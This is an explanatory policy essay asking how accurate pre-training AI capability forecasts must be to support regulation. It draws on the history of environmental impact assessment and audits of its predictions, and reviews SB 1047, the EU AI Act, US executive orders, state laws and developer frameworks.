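# How accurate must pre-training capability forecasts be to anchor regulation?

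## Predicting effects before approval, in construction and in AI

A pre-training capability forecast is a developer's prediction, made before a training run starts, of what the finished AI model will be able to do. Some AI laws and bills call for roughly this kind of prediction from the developers of the largest models. The prediction is needed early because a model that can help someone design a chemical weapon, for example, has that ability as soon as training ends, even if its developer never releases it. Thieves could copy it, or staff could misuse it, before any regulator had tested it. Because a model can't be tested before it exists, a rule that applies before training has to rest on a prediction. If the prediction is wrong, the rule will let through a run it should have caught or hold up a harmless one. How accurate do these forecasts have to be before a government can build rules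 on them?

Since 1970, governments have required published predictions of environmental harm before approving dams, mines, roads and many other projects, and researchers have later compared those predictions with what happened. Construction projects and language models differ in ways that affect how much forecast error is acceptable in regulation, but in both cases officials must decide before the effects are known, relying on experts' predictions.

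### Where environmental prediction came from

Environmental impact assessment (EIA) is the legal process of predicting a project's environmental effects before the authorities approve it. An environmental impact statement (EIS) is the document that publishes those predictions. Both go back to the US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which President Nixon signed on January 1, 1970. Its supporters feared that agencies would ignore a mere declaration of environmental policy, so they wanted the law to require agencies to act on it.

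That duty comes from the U.S. Congress' *Cooperation of agencies; reports; availability of information; recommendations*, which requires the responsible official to write a "detailed statement" for "major Federal actions significantly affecting the quality of the human environment". In the 1970 wording, the statement had to cover the action's environmental impact, any unavoidable harm, the alternatives, the relationship between short-term use and long-term productivity, and any resources the project would permanently commit. In 2023 Congress reworded the first item to "reasonably foreseeable" effects, which limits how much an agency has to speculate.

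Other governments quickly adopted the idea. INTOSAI WGEA's *Environmental Impact Assessment* (2016), a guide from the environmental working group of the world's national audit offices, lists Canada, Australia and France in the 1970s, Colombia in 1974 and Thailand in 1975. The European Community made assessments mandatory for some kinds of project in 1985, and the World Bank issued its own directive in 1989. By 2016 more than 100 countries, states and municipalities had written the principles into laws, guidelines or programmes.

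NEPA, the American original, requires an agency to study and publish a project's likely effects but leaves it free to decide what to do about them, a distinction that matters for AI rules. The U.S. Senate's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026), as introduced in September, would add to NEPA a statement that nothing in the statute "mandates a particular outcome". President Trump signed the act on December 3, 2026, and it further weakens the link between predicting a project's effects and approving it. Geman (2026), in *President Trump signs landmark infrastructure permitting bill*, reports new limits on the scope and length of reviews and on lawsuits over permits. Opponents now have 150 days to sue over a review, down from as long as six years, according to Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026). A court that finds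 a review flawed can only send it back to the agency, and the project may proceed in the meantime.

### How an assessment runs

Canada, for example, has assessed hydroelectric dams several times since 1995. One of the main worries is mercury. When a reservoir floods soil and plants, bacteria in the rotting matter turn mercury into a form that builds up in fish, and then in the people who eat them.

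The company that wants to build the dam first tells the authority where it will stand, how large it will be and what each phase involves. Officials then screen the proposal to decide whether it needs an assessment and how thorough the assessment should be. Australia has four levels of assessment, from a decision on the application alone up to a public inquiry. The Congressional Research Service's *H.R. 4776, Standardizing Permitting and Expediting Economic Development Act (SPEED Act)* summarises the United States rules from before the 2026 act. Under those rules, an agency generally writes a shorter document when it expects to find no significant impact or does not know how significant the effects are, and it writes no document for some categories of action. A large dam would normally get the full environmental impact statement (EIS).

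Next, the assessors narrow the study to the effects that matter and measure a baseline, in this case the mercury level in the fish before construction begins. Without a baseline, nobody could later tell what the dam had changed.

Consultants, usually working for the company, then predict how far mercury will rise, over what stretch of water, for how long, and whether the change will reverse. They work from earlier reservoirs and from what biologists know about how fish respond. INTOSAI WGEA calls predicting impacts "difficult and highly speculative", because people know so little about cause and effect in natural and human surroundings. The consultants also have to judge whether an effect is significant, which depends on both its size and what people value. Losing some sparrow habitat may be insignificant, while the same loss for whooping cranes, an endangered species, would be significant.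 The consultants propose ways to reduce the harm and predict what will remain afterward.

Under the American procedure in EPA's *National Environmental Policy Act Review Process*, which also predates the 2026 act, the agency then publishes a draft EIS, and the public has at least 45 days to comment. The agency answers the substantive comments in a final EIS, generally waits at least another 30 days, and then issues a Record of Decision with its reasons. These steps have made NEPA a primary way for the public to take part in federal decisions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)*. NASA's *What is an Environmental Impact Statement?* explains that the decision may also take into account cost, technical feasibility, the agency's mission and national objectives, so a forecast of contaminated fish would be one consideration among several.

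Approval often carries conditions, and two Canadian projects in the audit offices' guide suggest how useful these can be. The Coast Guard required the builder of a large construction project in British Columbia to hire an environmental monitor with the power to stop work. When heavy rain came and crews were not following the recommended procedures, the monitor halted the job before runoff could do serious damage. A golf course in Nova Scotia had similar rain and lapses, but nobody had arranged to monitor the construction, and the soil eroded.

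Follow-up begins when construction starts and consists of monitoring, evaluation, response and reporting. Without it, assessment becomes "a paper exercise to secure an approval" (*EIA Training Resource Manual*, 2002). For the Canadian dams, follow-up included measuring the mercury in fish and comparing it with the predicted levels. The company had to report on fish productivity every year, and the authority made its own field visits to check the reports, then ordered better follow-up on fish spawning.

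Follow-up is also needed to learn whether the predictions were accurate. A prediction audit compares the effects that assessors predicted before a project with those that occurred. It needs auditable predictions, which are precise enough, and backed by enough later data, for someone to judge them right or wrong. "Mercury in fish may increase somewhat" is too vague to audit. An auditor could check "Mercury in adult pike will no more than double, and will return to its present level within 25 years" if someone keeps measuring mercury in the pike. Errors that lean systematically toward predicting less harm, or more benefit, than occurred are called optimism bias.

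### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is, roughly, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, an early proposal for governing such models, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager estimate that the computing for one would likely cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

Because a full-scale training run is so expensive, developers first train a series of small models with different designs and data mixtures. They record each model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Loss tends to fall along a smooth curve as the runs get bigger, so developers can fit a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's performance to its size, data or training compute. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations).

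The main training run comes next. For weeks or months, many thousands of chips run the model as it predicts the next piece of text in an enormous collection, and the training program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, to reduce its errors. The resulting model continues text well but is awkward to use for much else.

Post-training, the further training after the main run, makes the model practical to use. Developers fine-tune it on examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems in areas such as mathematics or programming, and the training program strengthens whatever led to success. Much of current models' ability to reason and act as agents comes from this stage, which is a problem for anyone who forecasts from the main run alone.

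Developers then test the model on downstream tasks, which measure what it can do, such as solving mathematics problems, rather than its loss. Scores depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do through prompting, tools or fine-tuning. A model that fails a hacking exercise when given only a prompt may pass it with a code interpreter and ten more attempts, so a low score can result from a weak model or from too little elicitation.

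Finally, the developer decides whether to release the model, to whom, and with what safeguards. People continue to discover capabilities after that decision. Anderljung and colleagues point out that researchers have regularly found new ones in foundation models through fine-tuning, tools and better prompts.

### What a forecast might contain

The natural time to write a pre-training capability forecast is between the trial runs and the main run. By then the developer has a scaling law, knows how much compute it plans to use, and can extrapolate from its earlier models' test scores, but it has not yet paid for the main run. An environmental impact statement for a dam comes at a similar point, after the surveys and before construction.

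Such a forecast might begin with the planned training compute and the expected loss. A regulator could learn little about weapons or hacking from loss alone, so the developer would also have to predict scores on particular downstream tasks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer expects its model to complete between 40 and 56 percent of the exercises in a given hacking test, with a one in twenty chance of more than 70 percent. For anyone to audit this later, the developer would have to state what post-training it plans and how hard the testers will work at elicitation, since a change in either could move the score outside the range. A forecast of "substantially better at cybersecurity than our previous model" would be as useless as the vague sentence about mercury.

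If the finished model completes 65 percent of the exercises, the developer has under-forecast its capability, which is the most worrying kind of forecasting error for safety.

Developers may not be able to forecast dangerous capabilities. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that the capabilities of new models "are not reliably predictable", because researchers had repeatedly seen abilities appear or improve suddenly. They also raised the possibility of licensing the development of frontier models as well as their deployment, which is in tension with that view. Most of the safety standards they suggest rely on testing an existing model, which requires no forecast. But an authority that licensed training runs would have no model to test, so it would have to judge the developer's precautions or trust a forecast.

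### Three jobs for a forecast

A forecast can do three jobs in a rule, and a legislature could give it any one of them without the others.

1. **Trigger closer scrutiny.** A forecast above some level brings in the regulator or outside testers. Below that level the developer carries on as usual. Screening does this job for dams.
2. **Set conditions.** The run may go ahead, but a forecast of strong hacking ability obliges the developer to guard the weights more tightly (whoever copies the weights has the model) or to run extra tests. The monitor in British Columbia was a condition of this sort.
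3. **Decide whether the run may go ahead.** Above some level, the authority refuses permission. Under many countries' EIA systems an authority can turn a dam down, whereas NEPA by itself never requires a refusal.

Each job needs a capability threshold, the level at which the rule imposes duties or limits. Because forecasts can be wrong, a cautious legislature would add a safety margin, so that the rule starts to apply somewhat below the threshold. If the threshold is 60 percent on the hacking test and the margin is 10 points, the rule covers any run with a central forecast of 50 percent or more. The developer in the example above, with a central forecast of 48, is not covered and then produces a model that scores 65. A margin of 15 points would have covered that run, but also the run of a developer who forecast 48 and got 48. If the forecast only triggers scrutiny, the second developer might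 lose a few weeks to unnecessary testing, but if it decides whether the run may start, that developer could lose the whole model.

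## What AI rules ask developers to predict before training

The AI laws that apply before training mostly require a developer to predict how large the training run will be, which it can work out from its own plans. Hardly any require it to predict what the finished model will be able to do. A California bill came closest in the spring of 2024, but a committee removed the requirement in June.

### The exemption in SB 1047

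State Senator Scott Wiener's Senate Bill 1047 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, roughly ten times the computing any model had used at the time. It dealt mainly with "hazardous capabilities", such as the ability to help someone cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or do at least $500 million of damage by hacking critical infrastructure. The ability to cause comparable harm while acting on its own also counted.

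The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) analyzes the March version of the bill. That version required every developer of a covered model to decide, before training, whether it could make a "positive safety determination". To make one, the developer had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to one, after allowing for a safety margin and for later fine-tuning by others. It then had to certify the determination under penalty of perjury and send it, with its reasons, to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division.

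A developer that couldn't make the determination could still train, but it first had to protect the weights against theft, build in a way to shut the model down, and write a safety protocol with specific tests. It ran those tests after training and could make the determination if the results were good enough. The conditions a run had to meet therefore depended on the forecast, and developers didn't need official approval. The bill barred developers without a determination from starting training if an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm remained, but it left that judgment to them.

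In April, amendments to the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) made the determination optional for developers and renamed it a "limited duty exemption". The June 5 text also lowered the standard of proof to "reasonable assurance" that the model would not come close to a hazardous capability, and specified that this didn't mean full or practical certainty.

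The June text also exempted a model if its general capability would be no greater than that of an exempt model, or of a smaller one that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities". This is easier to forecast than an absolute level of skill at, say, weapons design, because the developer has a finished model to compare with. The option would have suited companies behind the frontier. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, a commentary on the bill, predicted that exemptions would be common because many models above the compute threshold would turn out to be harmless.

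The bill set no numerical standard of accuracy. It did not specify how wide the safety margin should be, and it left it to the Frontier Model Division to issue guidance on relevant benchmarks by July 2026. A developer that made a good-faith mistake stayed within the law if it reported the mistake within 30 days of finishing training and stopped running the model until it met the other duties. It lost that protection if it had ignored a risk already identified by a standards body or the developer of a comparable model.

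This would have worked better for some mistakes than for others. A developer can switch off a model that turns out more capable than forecast. But an exempt developer would not have had to meet the bill's security requirements, so a thief might have copied the weights before anyone noticed the error.

The California Chamber of Commerce had a different objection to the exemption. It argued that a developer has to train a model to test it, but couldn't train it until it had determined that the model was safe, a "perpetual catch-22". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes this objection with approval in its analysis for a June 18 hearing, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), and calls it confusing that developers had to assess a model before it existed.

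The Chamber overstated its case, because the June text let a developer train without an exemption as long as it took the precautions first. The committee separately reasoned that it made little sense to excuse some models above the compute threshold from the whole regime when the bill presumed that such models were risky.

The committee's amendments removed the exemption. Every covered developer would have to take precautions before training and assess the finished model before using or releasing it. The bill still required a little prediction, since the safety protocol had to give reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk. The legislature passed a later version, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024.

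### Reporting planned runs under Executive Order 14110

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, printed in the Federal Register (2023), told the Commerce Department to collect reports on "ongoing or planned" training of dual-use foundation models. It defined these models partly by whether they performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health.

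Nobody can be sure whether an untrained model fits that definition, so the order used compute instead. Until the department chose other criteria, companies had to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A separate clause about foreign customers of American cloud companies explicitly used compute as a proxy for capability, treating a model as potentially useful for malicious hacking if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations on a sufficiently large cluster of chips.

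The department surveyed developers in January 2024 and proposed a permanent rule that September in the Federal Register (2024). Every quarter, companies would have had to notify the department of any training run above 10²⁶ operations that they planned for the six months after the notice was due. The department would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. The questions would have covered the planned activities, the security of the training process and the weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous abilities in an existing model. The proposal also let officials ask about other safety matters, so they could have requested a capability forecast, but companies would not have had to volunteer one.

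The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before the proposed rule became final. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2026 expands voluntary national security oversight of frontier models but does not introduce licensing. Mondaq's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* adds that the 2026 order may not be interpreted as authorizing mandatory permits to develop or release a model.

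### The European Union's notification duty and code of practice

The EU AI Act imposes a similar duty, which is in force. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high-impact capabilities", and so classes it as a model with systemic risk. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this condition, or of learning that it will. According to a recital, developers can know before training ends that they will exceed the threshold because they allocate computing well in advance of a large run.

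In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission expects developers to estimate the total number of training operations before the main run starts. It accepts any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30 percent. This is an accuracy standard for a prediction made before training, but it applies to the number of operations, not to capability.

The notification triggers closer scrutiny. The developer of a model with systemic risk has to evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Act set August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could fine developers for breaking them. Article 52 also contains a provision that loosely resembles the California exemption. A developer may argue in its notification that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, despite the amount of computing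 used to train it. If the developer notifies before training, the argument has to rest on a forecast. Unlike in California, the Commission decides whether to accept the argument.

Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter covers capability forecasting in more detail than the Act does. Each signatory defines tiers of risk, usually in terms of what a model can do. It must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the signatory must explain the assumptions and uncertainties behind it. The signatory includes the estimate in its safety framework, which it gives to the Commission's AI Office within five business days of confirming the framework.

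This forecast covers a series of models, so it may not show what any particular run will produce. A company could train two models in a year and correctly predict that one of them would reach the next tier without identifying which. The estimate still has consequences, because the framework must describe the safeguards each tier would require, and signatories promise to act before proceeding when they can foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable. They also promise to leave a safety margin for uncertainty, including capability gains after the assessment and weak elicitation during it.

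OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

### California and New York after SB 1047

Wiener introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, in 2025. His office's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* described it as a transparency requirement for the largest AI companies, based on the advice of a working group that Newsom had convened. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

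SB 53 requires no capability forecast, and its publication and reporting duties all concern models that already exist. Its threshold is again 10²⁶ operations, counting both the computing a developer has used and what it intends to use, so a company can fall under the law when it starts a run. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework that explains how it sets capability thresholds and checks whether its models have crossed them. It must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time the model is released, and give the state regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally.

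The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on condition of amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The amended act requires developers to publish frameworks, as SB 53 does, but to report incidents more quickly. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

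The think tank CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks. A legislature that takes this approach doesn't have to decide how accurate a forecast must be. It learns how a company intends to judge a finished model, but officials may hear nothing about a particular training run until it is over.

### The bills in Congress

By December 2026, Congress was considering three serious frontier AI bills, none of which had become law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. They would also leave stronger state laws in place, whereas the earlier draft that became the FRONTIER Act included a three-year preemption clause, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier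 AI Goes Federal*.

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. It sets no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent verification organizations to evaluate models. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the original bill in July 2026 with four cosponsors from both parties. Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte's formal support.

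Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a license before an advanced model could be released. Hashim and colleagues write that this would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. Because the license applies at release, the regulator could rely on tests instead of a forecast, but the license would come too late to prevent earlier theft or internal misuse.

The SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators working inside AI companies test models before internal use as well as before release. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer issued the outline on November 19 (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and a discussion draft followed. Testing before internal use would close part of the gap MONITOR leaves, but the tests would still come after training.

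The draft would allow the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, to require companies to set and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs". To keep to a limit on inputs such as compute, a company would only need to track its use. A limit on capability growth would be much harder to keep, because the company would have to predict before a run how much better the new model would be than the last one. If its forecast was too low, it could break the limit unintentionally and find out only during or after training. Depending on how CAISI wrote the requirement, a forecast could determine whether a run went ahead. Most of the draft's measures would start only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

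### What developers have promised

Company frameworks have put more weight on forecasts than any law now in force, at least on paper. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI promised to tighten security if a model reached, or was forecast to reach, a "high" level of risk in areas such as hacking and biological weapons. If it forecast a "critical" level, it promised to have enough safeguards in place by the time the model got there. A forecast could therefore stop development if the safeguards weren't ready. The April 2025 revision ties the duties to the capability a system reaches. Systems at the "high" level need safeguards before release, and those at the "critical" level also need them during development.

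Other companies planned to test often enough that they wouldn't need to predict far ahead. Under its May 2024 framework, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Anthropic's October 2024 policy required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements. Staff were also to forecast informally how much further training and better elicitation might raise the scores before the next full assessment. Frequent testing still relies on a prediction that the model won't pass a dangerous level between tests, but that prediction is short-range, and the developer already has a model to test.

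Companies write and revise these frameworks and judge their own compliance, so a promise to act on a forecast binds a company only as long as it wants to keep it. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to assess the risks of their frontier models before release and, "as appropriate, before and during training". Under this wording, each company decides when an assessment before training is appropriate.

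OpenAI had gone further in 2023, suggesting that it might become important to get "independent review before starting to train future systems", according to a passage from an open letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprints. Reviewers would need to know what the developer expected the model to do. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane et al., 2023) proposed that developers look for warning signs in smaller experimental models before they start a frontier run. A developer that shared those results with a regulator, along with the capabilities it expected at full scale, would be providing most of a pre-training capability forecast.

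### Training compute as the alternative

Lawmakers keep returning to training compute because a developer can calculate it before the run. A common rule of thumb for language models multiplies the number of parameters (the weights in use) by the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data, and then by six. Take an invented model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens:

6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations

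The developer can check this against its hardware. If 50,000 chips each carry out 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second for 70 days, the total is again about 1.2 × 10²⁶. Both calculations put the run above the American thresholds and at about twelve times the European one. An outsider who knows the number of chips and the dates can repeat the second calculation without knowing the model's design.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that compute is the best available first filter because it correlates with capability and risk, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it. But they call it an imperfect proxy for risk and don't want regulators to use it alone to decide what precautions a developer must take. They think crossing the threshold should lead to notification, evaluations and a risk assessment, and that the results should determine the precautions.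 Article 52 and Executive Order 14110 both use compute in roughly this way.

A compute threshold still relies on prediction. A legislature that chooses 10²⁶ is predicting, once for all developers, that models below the line are unlikely to be dangerous enough to need the rule. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection expected the number to become outdated, either because better data and designs might make a 10²⁵ model dangerous or because 10²⁶ models might prove harmless and create pointless paperwork for the regulator. Its amendments therefore let the Frontier Model Division adjust the number from 2027. The link between compute and capability has weakened since those amendments, which makes the legislature's forecast harder to get right.

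SB 1047 would also have left the original developer responsible for a model until someone else had fine-tuned it with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, almost a third of the amount of training that would have brought a model under the bill. The committee doubted that a developer could guarantee safety across such a wide range of fine-tuning. It pointed out that, according to OpenAI, a model's behavior starts to change after 50 to 100 training examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, whereas according to leaked figures, GPT-4 was originally trained on 13 trillion tokens.

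Until June 2024, California's SB 1047 also used a threshold that combined compute with performance. The bill covered any model trained with enough compute that its developer could reasonably expect it to match, on common benchmarks, a 2024 model trained with 10²⁶ operations. This threshold would have kept up with improving algorithms, but developers would have had to forecast benchmark scores to learn whether the law applied to them. The California Legislature's June 5 text replaced that clause with a requirement that the computing also cost more than $100 million at market prices.

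The table below runs from the instruments that put most weight on a capability forecast to those that put least.

| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | What the developer predicts, and when | Who receives it | Job of the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, March 2024 version | Replaced; final bill vetoed | That the model will have no hazardous capability, before training | Frontier Model Division | Sets conditions |
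| OpenAI framework, December 2023 | Replaced | That a model will reach a "high" or "critical" risk level, during development | The company itself | Sets conditions; could stop development |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Possibly that capability growth will stay within a bound | CAISI | Could set conditions or decide whether a run goes ahead |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, in use | When a model will exceed the highest risk tier reached so far | EU AI Office | Prompts safeguards |
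| EU AI Act, Article 52 | In force | That training compute will pass 10²⁵, within two weeks of knowing | European Commission | Triggers scrutiny |
| Executive Order 14110 and proposed rule | Revoked; never final | Runs above 10²⁶ planned for the next six months, every quarter | Commerce Department | Triggers scrutiny |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | In force; takes effect January 2027 | Only whether planned compute will pass 10²⁶ | No separate filing | Determines who is covered |
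| MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts | Proposed | No capability forecast; evaluators test finished models | Not applicable | None |

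## How often environmental predictions proved accurate

Researchers auditing environmental predictions have rated from about a quarter to nearly four-fifths of them accurate. They studied different projects, but much of the gap comes from how they counted. A claim that capability forecasts are 80 percent accurate would likewise depend on which forecasts were tested and how close to the outcome they had to be to count as accurate.

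Audits are also scarce. In NEPA's first decade, 75 federal agencies wrote 10,475 environmental impact statements, and the main American audit covers 29 of them. Dipper (1998), in *Monitoring and Post-auditing in Environmental Impact Assessment*, reviewed the published audits and concluded that auditing was not widespread. EIANZ, the professional institute for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand, knows of only "a handful of studies" on accuracy, with mixed results (*Dealing with uncertainty in impact assessment*).

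### How an audit works

The auditor uses judgment in choosing a sample of statements, picking out the predictions in them, looking for data on what happened afterward, and rating how well the predictions match the data.

Paul Culhane's audit of American environmental impact statements appears in Environment Canada's *Audit and Evaluation in Environmental Assessment and Management* (1987), the proceedings of a conference in Banff. He drew 150 statements at random from those filed between 1974 and 1978, found out which projects had gone ahead, and chose 29 to investigate. The 29 were not a purely random sample, because Culhane wanted similar numbers of water projects, public lands plans, highways, urban buildings and energy projects. He also wanted projects that fell into ten geographic clusters, to reduce travel, and were old enough to have about five years of data.

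His team then marked every passage in the 29 final statements about each project's future consequences, which gave 1,105 forecasts. They classified each forecast by subject, precision and other features. When one investigator later repeated part of this work on 288 forecasts, 11.5 percent of the classifications differed.

Clark, Bisset and Tomlinson at the University of Aberdeen used a narrower definition when they audited four British projects. They counted only predictions of a change, or of no change, in the natural, physical environment. They excluded predictions of how much of a chemical would leave a company's waste pipe, because those described the factory. They included predictions of how much would end up in the surrounding water, or of what it would do there. By that standard, a developer's forecast of its training compute would not count as a prediction of effects.

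Culhane's field teams next looked for outcome data on a selection of forecasts from each statement and ended up with 239 impacts to check. They used records the agencies and local governments already had and interviewed 120 people who knew the projects.

Culhane had planned to finish by statistically comparing trends before and after each project. This required at least two measurements from before construction and two predicted values for afterward. Only 21 of the 1,105 forecasts gave a series of values over time, and the outcome data were patchy too, so he dropped the plan and rated the impacts case by case. He called this the "interocular trauma test", a term he took from the methodologist Donald Campbell, because an effect counts only if it is obvious enough to hit the researcher between the eyes.

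### What makes a prediction testable

From the literature on environmental assessment, Culhane took six elements of an ideal prediction:

1. a number;
2. a technically appropriate unit of measurement;
3. the people or resources that the project will affect;
4. the time at which the effect will occur;
5. an explicit statement of how significant the effect is;
6. the probability that it will occur.

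Few of the 1,105 forecasts came close to this standard. Under a quarter contained a number. Another 11 percent predicted no impact, which an auditor can treat as a forecast of zero, and the remaining 65 percent were purely verbal. More than half had no unit of measurement. Only one gave a numerical probability, while the rest mostly used words such as "will" or "could". When the writers commented on significance, they called effects insignificant about seven times as often as significant.

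The Aberdeen team found the same kind of language in Britain. One statement warned that a major oil spill would have "potentially disastrous effects on fish spawning areas". The team could not test this because nobody could tell how many fish would have to die for it to be true. The oil company BP reviewed its own sites every three years, partly to check its predictions, but many of its early assessments were not designed to make testable predictions.

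Whether the vagueness matters depends on what the prediction is for. In the same volume, Peter Duinker argues that forecasts are "better quantitative and wrong than qualitative and untestable". Culhane disagrees. He thinks Congress wanted agencies to consider the consequences of their projects and open their plans to outside scrutiny, and a sensible verbal forecast can serve both purposes. This is a fair defense of a law like NEPA, but it works less well for a rule with a capability threshold, because a regulator can't tell from a verbal forecast whether the developer expects its model to be above or below the threshold.

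### From "close" to "inconsistent"

For example, Culhane rated as "close" a forecast about Paint Creek Dam in Ohio. The Army Corps of Engineers predicted that the reservoir would separate into layers in warm months, with an upper layer 10 to 20 feet deep and no oxygen at the bottom. The Corps then measured temperature and oxygen at different depths about once a month for years. The layers formed, the deep water lost its oxygen, and the upper layer was usually closer to 10 feet deep than to 20.

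Shepard Park was a large housing development in St. Paul, Minnesota. In its 1977 statement, the Department of Housing and Urban Development wrote that school enrollment was falling and that the school system therefore "has sufficient capacity to handle additional students". Enrollment kept falling for a while. But the forecast would have stayed true even if the development had doubled the local school's enrollment, because the school had about 300 students at the time and had held almost 600 at the start of the decade. Culhane classified the impact as within the range of a vague forecast.

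The department was more definite about Newington Forest, a Virginia subdivision just north of a firing range, writing that there was "no possibility that projectiles would overshoot the range". In April 1983, poor shooting by a group of military police sent a few dozen bullets into several houses and yards. Culhane rated the forecast "inconsistent".

A forecast can also fail when the builder does exactly what it planned. The Corps deepened a channel near Boston for larger tankers, and the expected savings on shipping were the main economic reason for the project. After the work, the number of deep-draft ships fell, because the power station that had been their main customer had closed and large tankers had trouble reaching the remaining oil terminals further upriver.

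Of the 239 impacts, Culhane rated 65 close to the forecast, 64 within the range of a vague forecast, and 15 inconsistent with it. Many of the others went in the right direction but by the wrong amount, or the data were too noisy to show the predicted effect. From these ratings one can get very different accuracy rates:

- Counting only the "close" cases gives 65 ÷ 239, or 27 percent.
- Culhane also sorted his ratings into four ranks. Counting everything in the top two, which include the vague forecasts, gives 154 ÷ 239, or 64 percent.
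- Counting everything except the "inconsistent" cases gives 224 ÷ 239, or 94 percent.

Culhane called the forecasts "not inaccurate", an intentional double negative, and considered only about a third of them tolerably accurate. The 27 percent figure is the most relevant to an official who has to compare a forecast with a threshold, because the middle figure includes dozens of forecasts that almost any outcome would have satisfied.

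Even 27 percent somewhat overstates how accurate the forecasts were, because the sample includes 35 promises to reduce harm, such as the Corps' pledge to monitor its rock blasting. An agency largely controls whether it keeps a promise, and 22 of the 35 were "close". Without the promises, 43 of 204 forecasts were close, or 21 percent.

### Predictions that nobody could check

The Aberdeen audits covered the oil terminals at Sullom Voe and Flotta, a steelworks at Redcar, and the Cow Green reservoir. Bisset published on the audits in 1984, and Clark, Bisset and Tomlinson give the counts for each project. The four projects had 791 predictions in total. The team could audit 94 of them and reached a firm verdict on 77. Of these, 44 were accurate, which is 57 percent of the predictions with a verdict and 6 percent of all 791.

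The team interpreted vague predictions as best it could and gave up on only 19. It could not test 395 predictions for Flotta because they described how oil would behave if it spilled in particular conditions, which never arose. At Redcar, 160 of the 220 predictions became obsolete because the designers changed the steelworks after the consultants had made their calculations. Across all four projects, the team could not test another 87 predictions because it lacked data on what had happened.

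Capability forecasts could fail in the same ways. A change in post-training plans could make a forecast obsolete, much as the redesign did at Redcar. A prediction of what a model could do for a team of expert hackers also remains untested until such a team is given the model.

A later and larger British audit had less trouble. Wood, Dipper and Jones (2000), in *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*, examined 865 predictions from 28 projects through site visits, interviews and documents. They could audit 488 of the predictions and judged 383 of those accurate or nearly accurate. The usual headline divides the second number by the first:

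383 ÷ 488 = 79 percent

Dividing by all the predictions gives a much lower figure:

383 ÷ 865 = 44 percent

The lower figure treats all 377 unaudited predictions as wrong. If all of them were right, the rate would be (383 + 377) ÷ 865, or 88 percent. So if the auditors judged the rest correctly, the true rate for all the predictions is between 44 and 88 percent. The same calculation for the Aberdeen audits gives a range of 6 to 96 percent, which is too wide to be useful.

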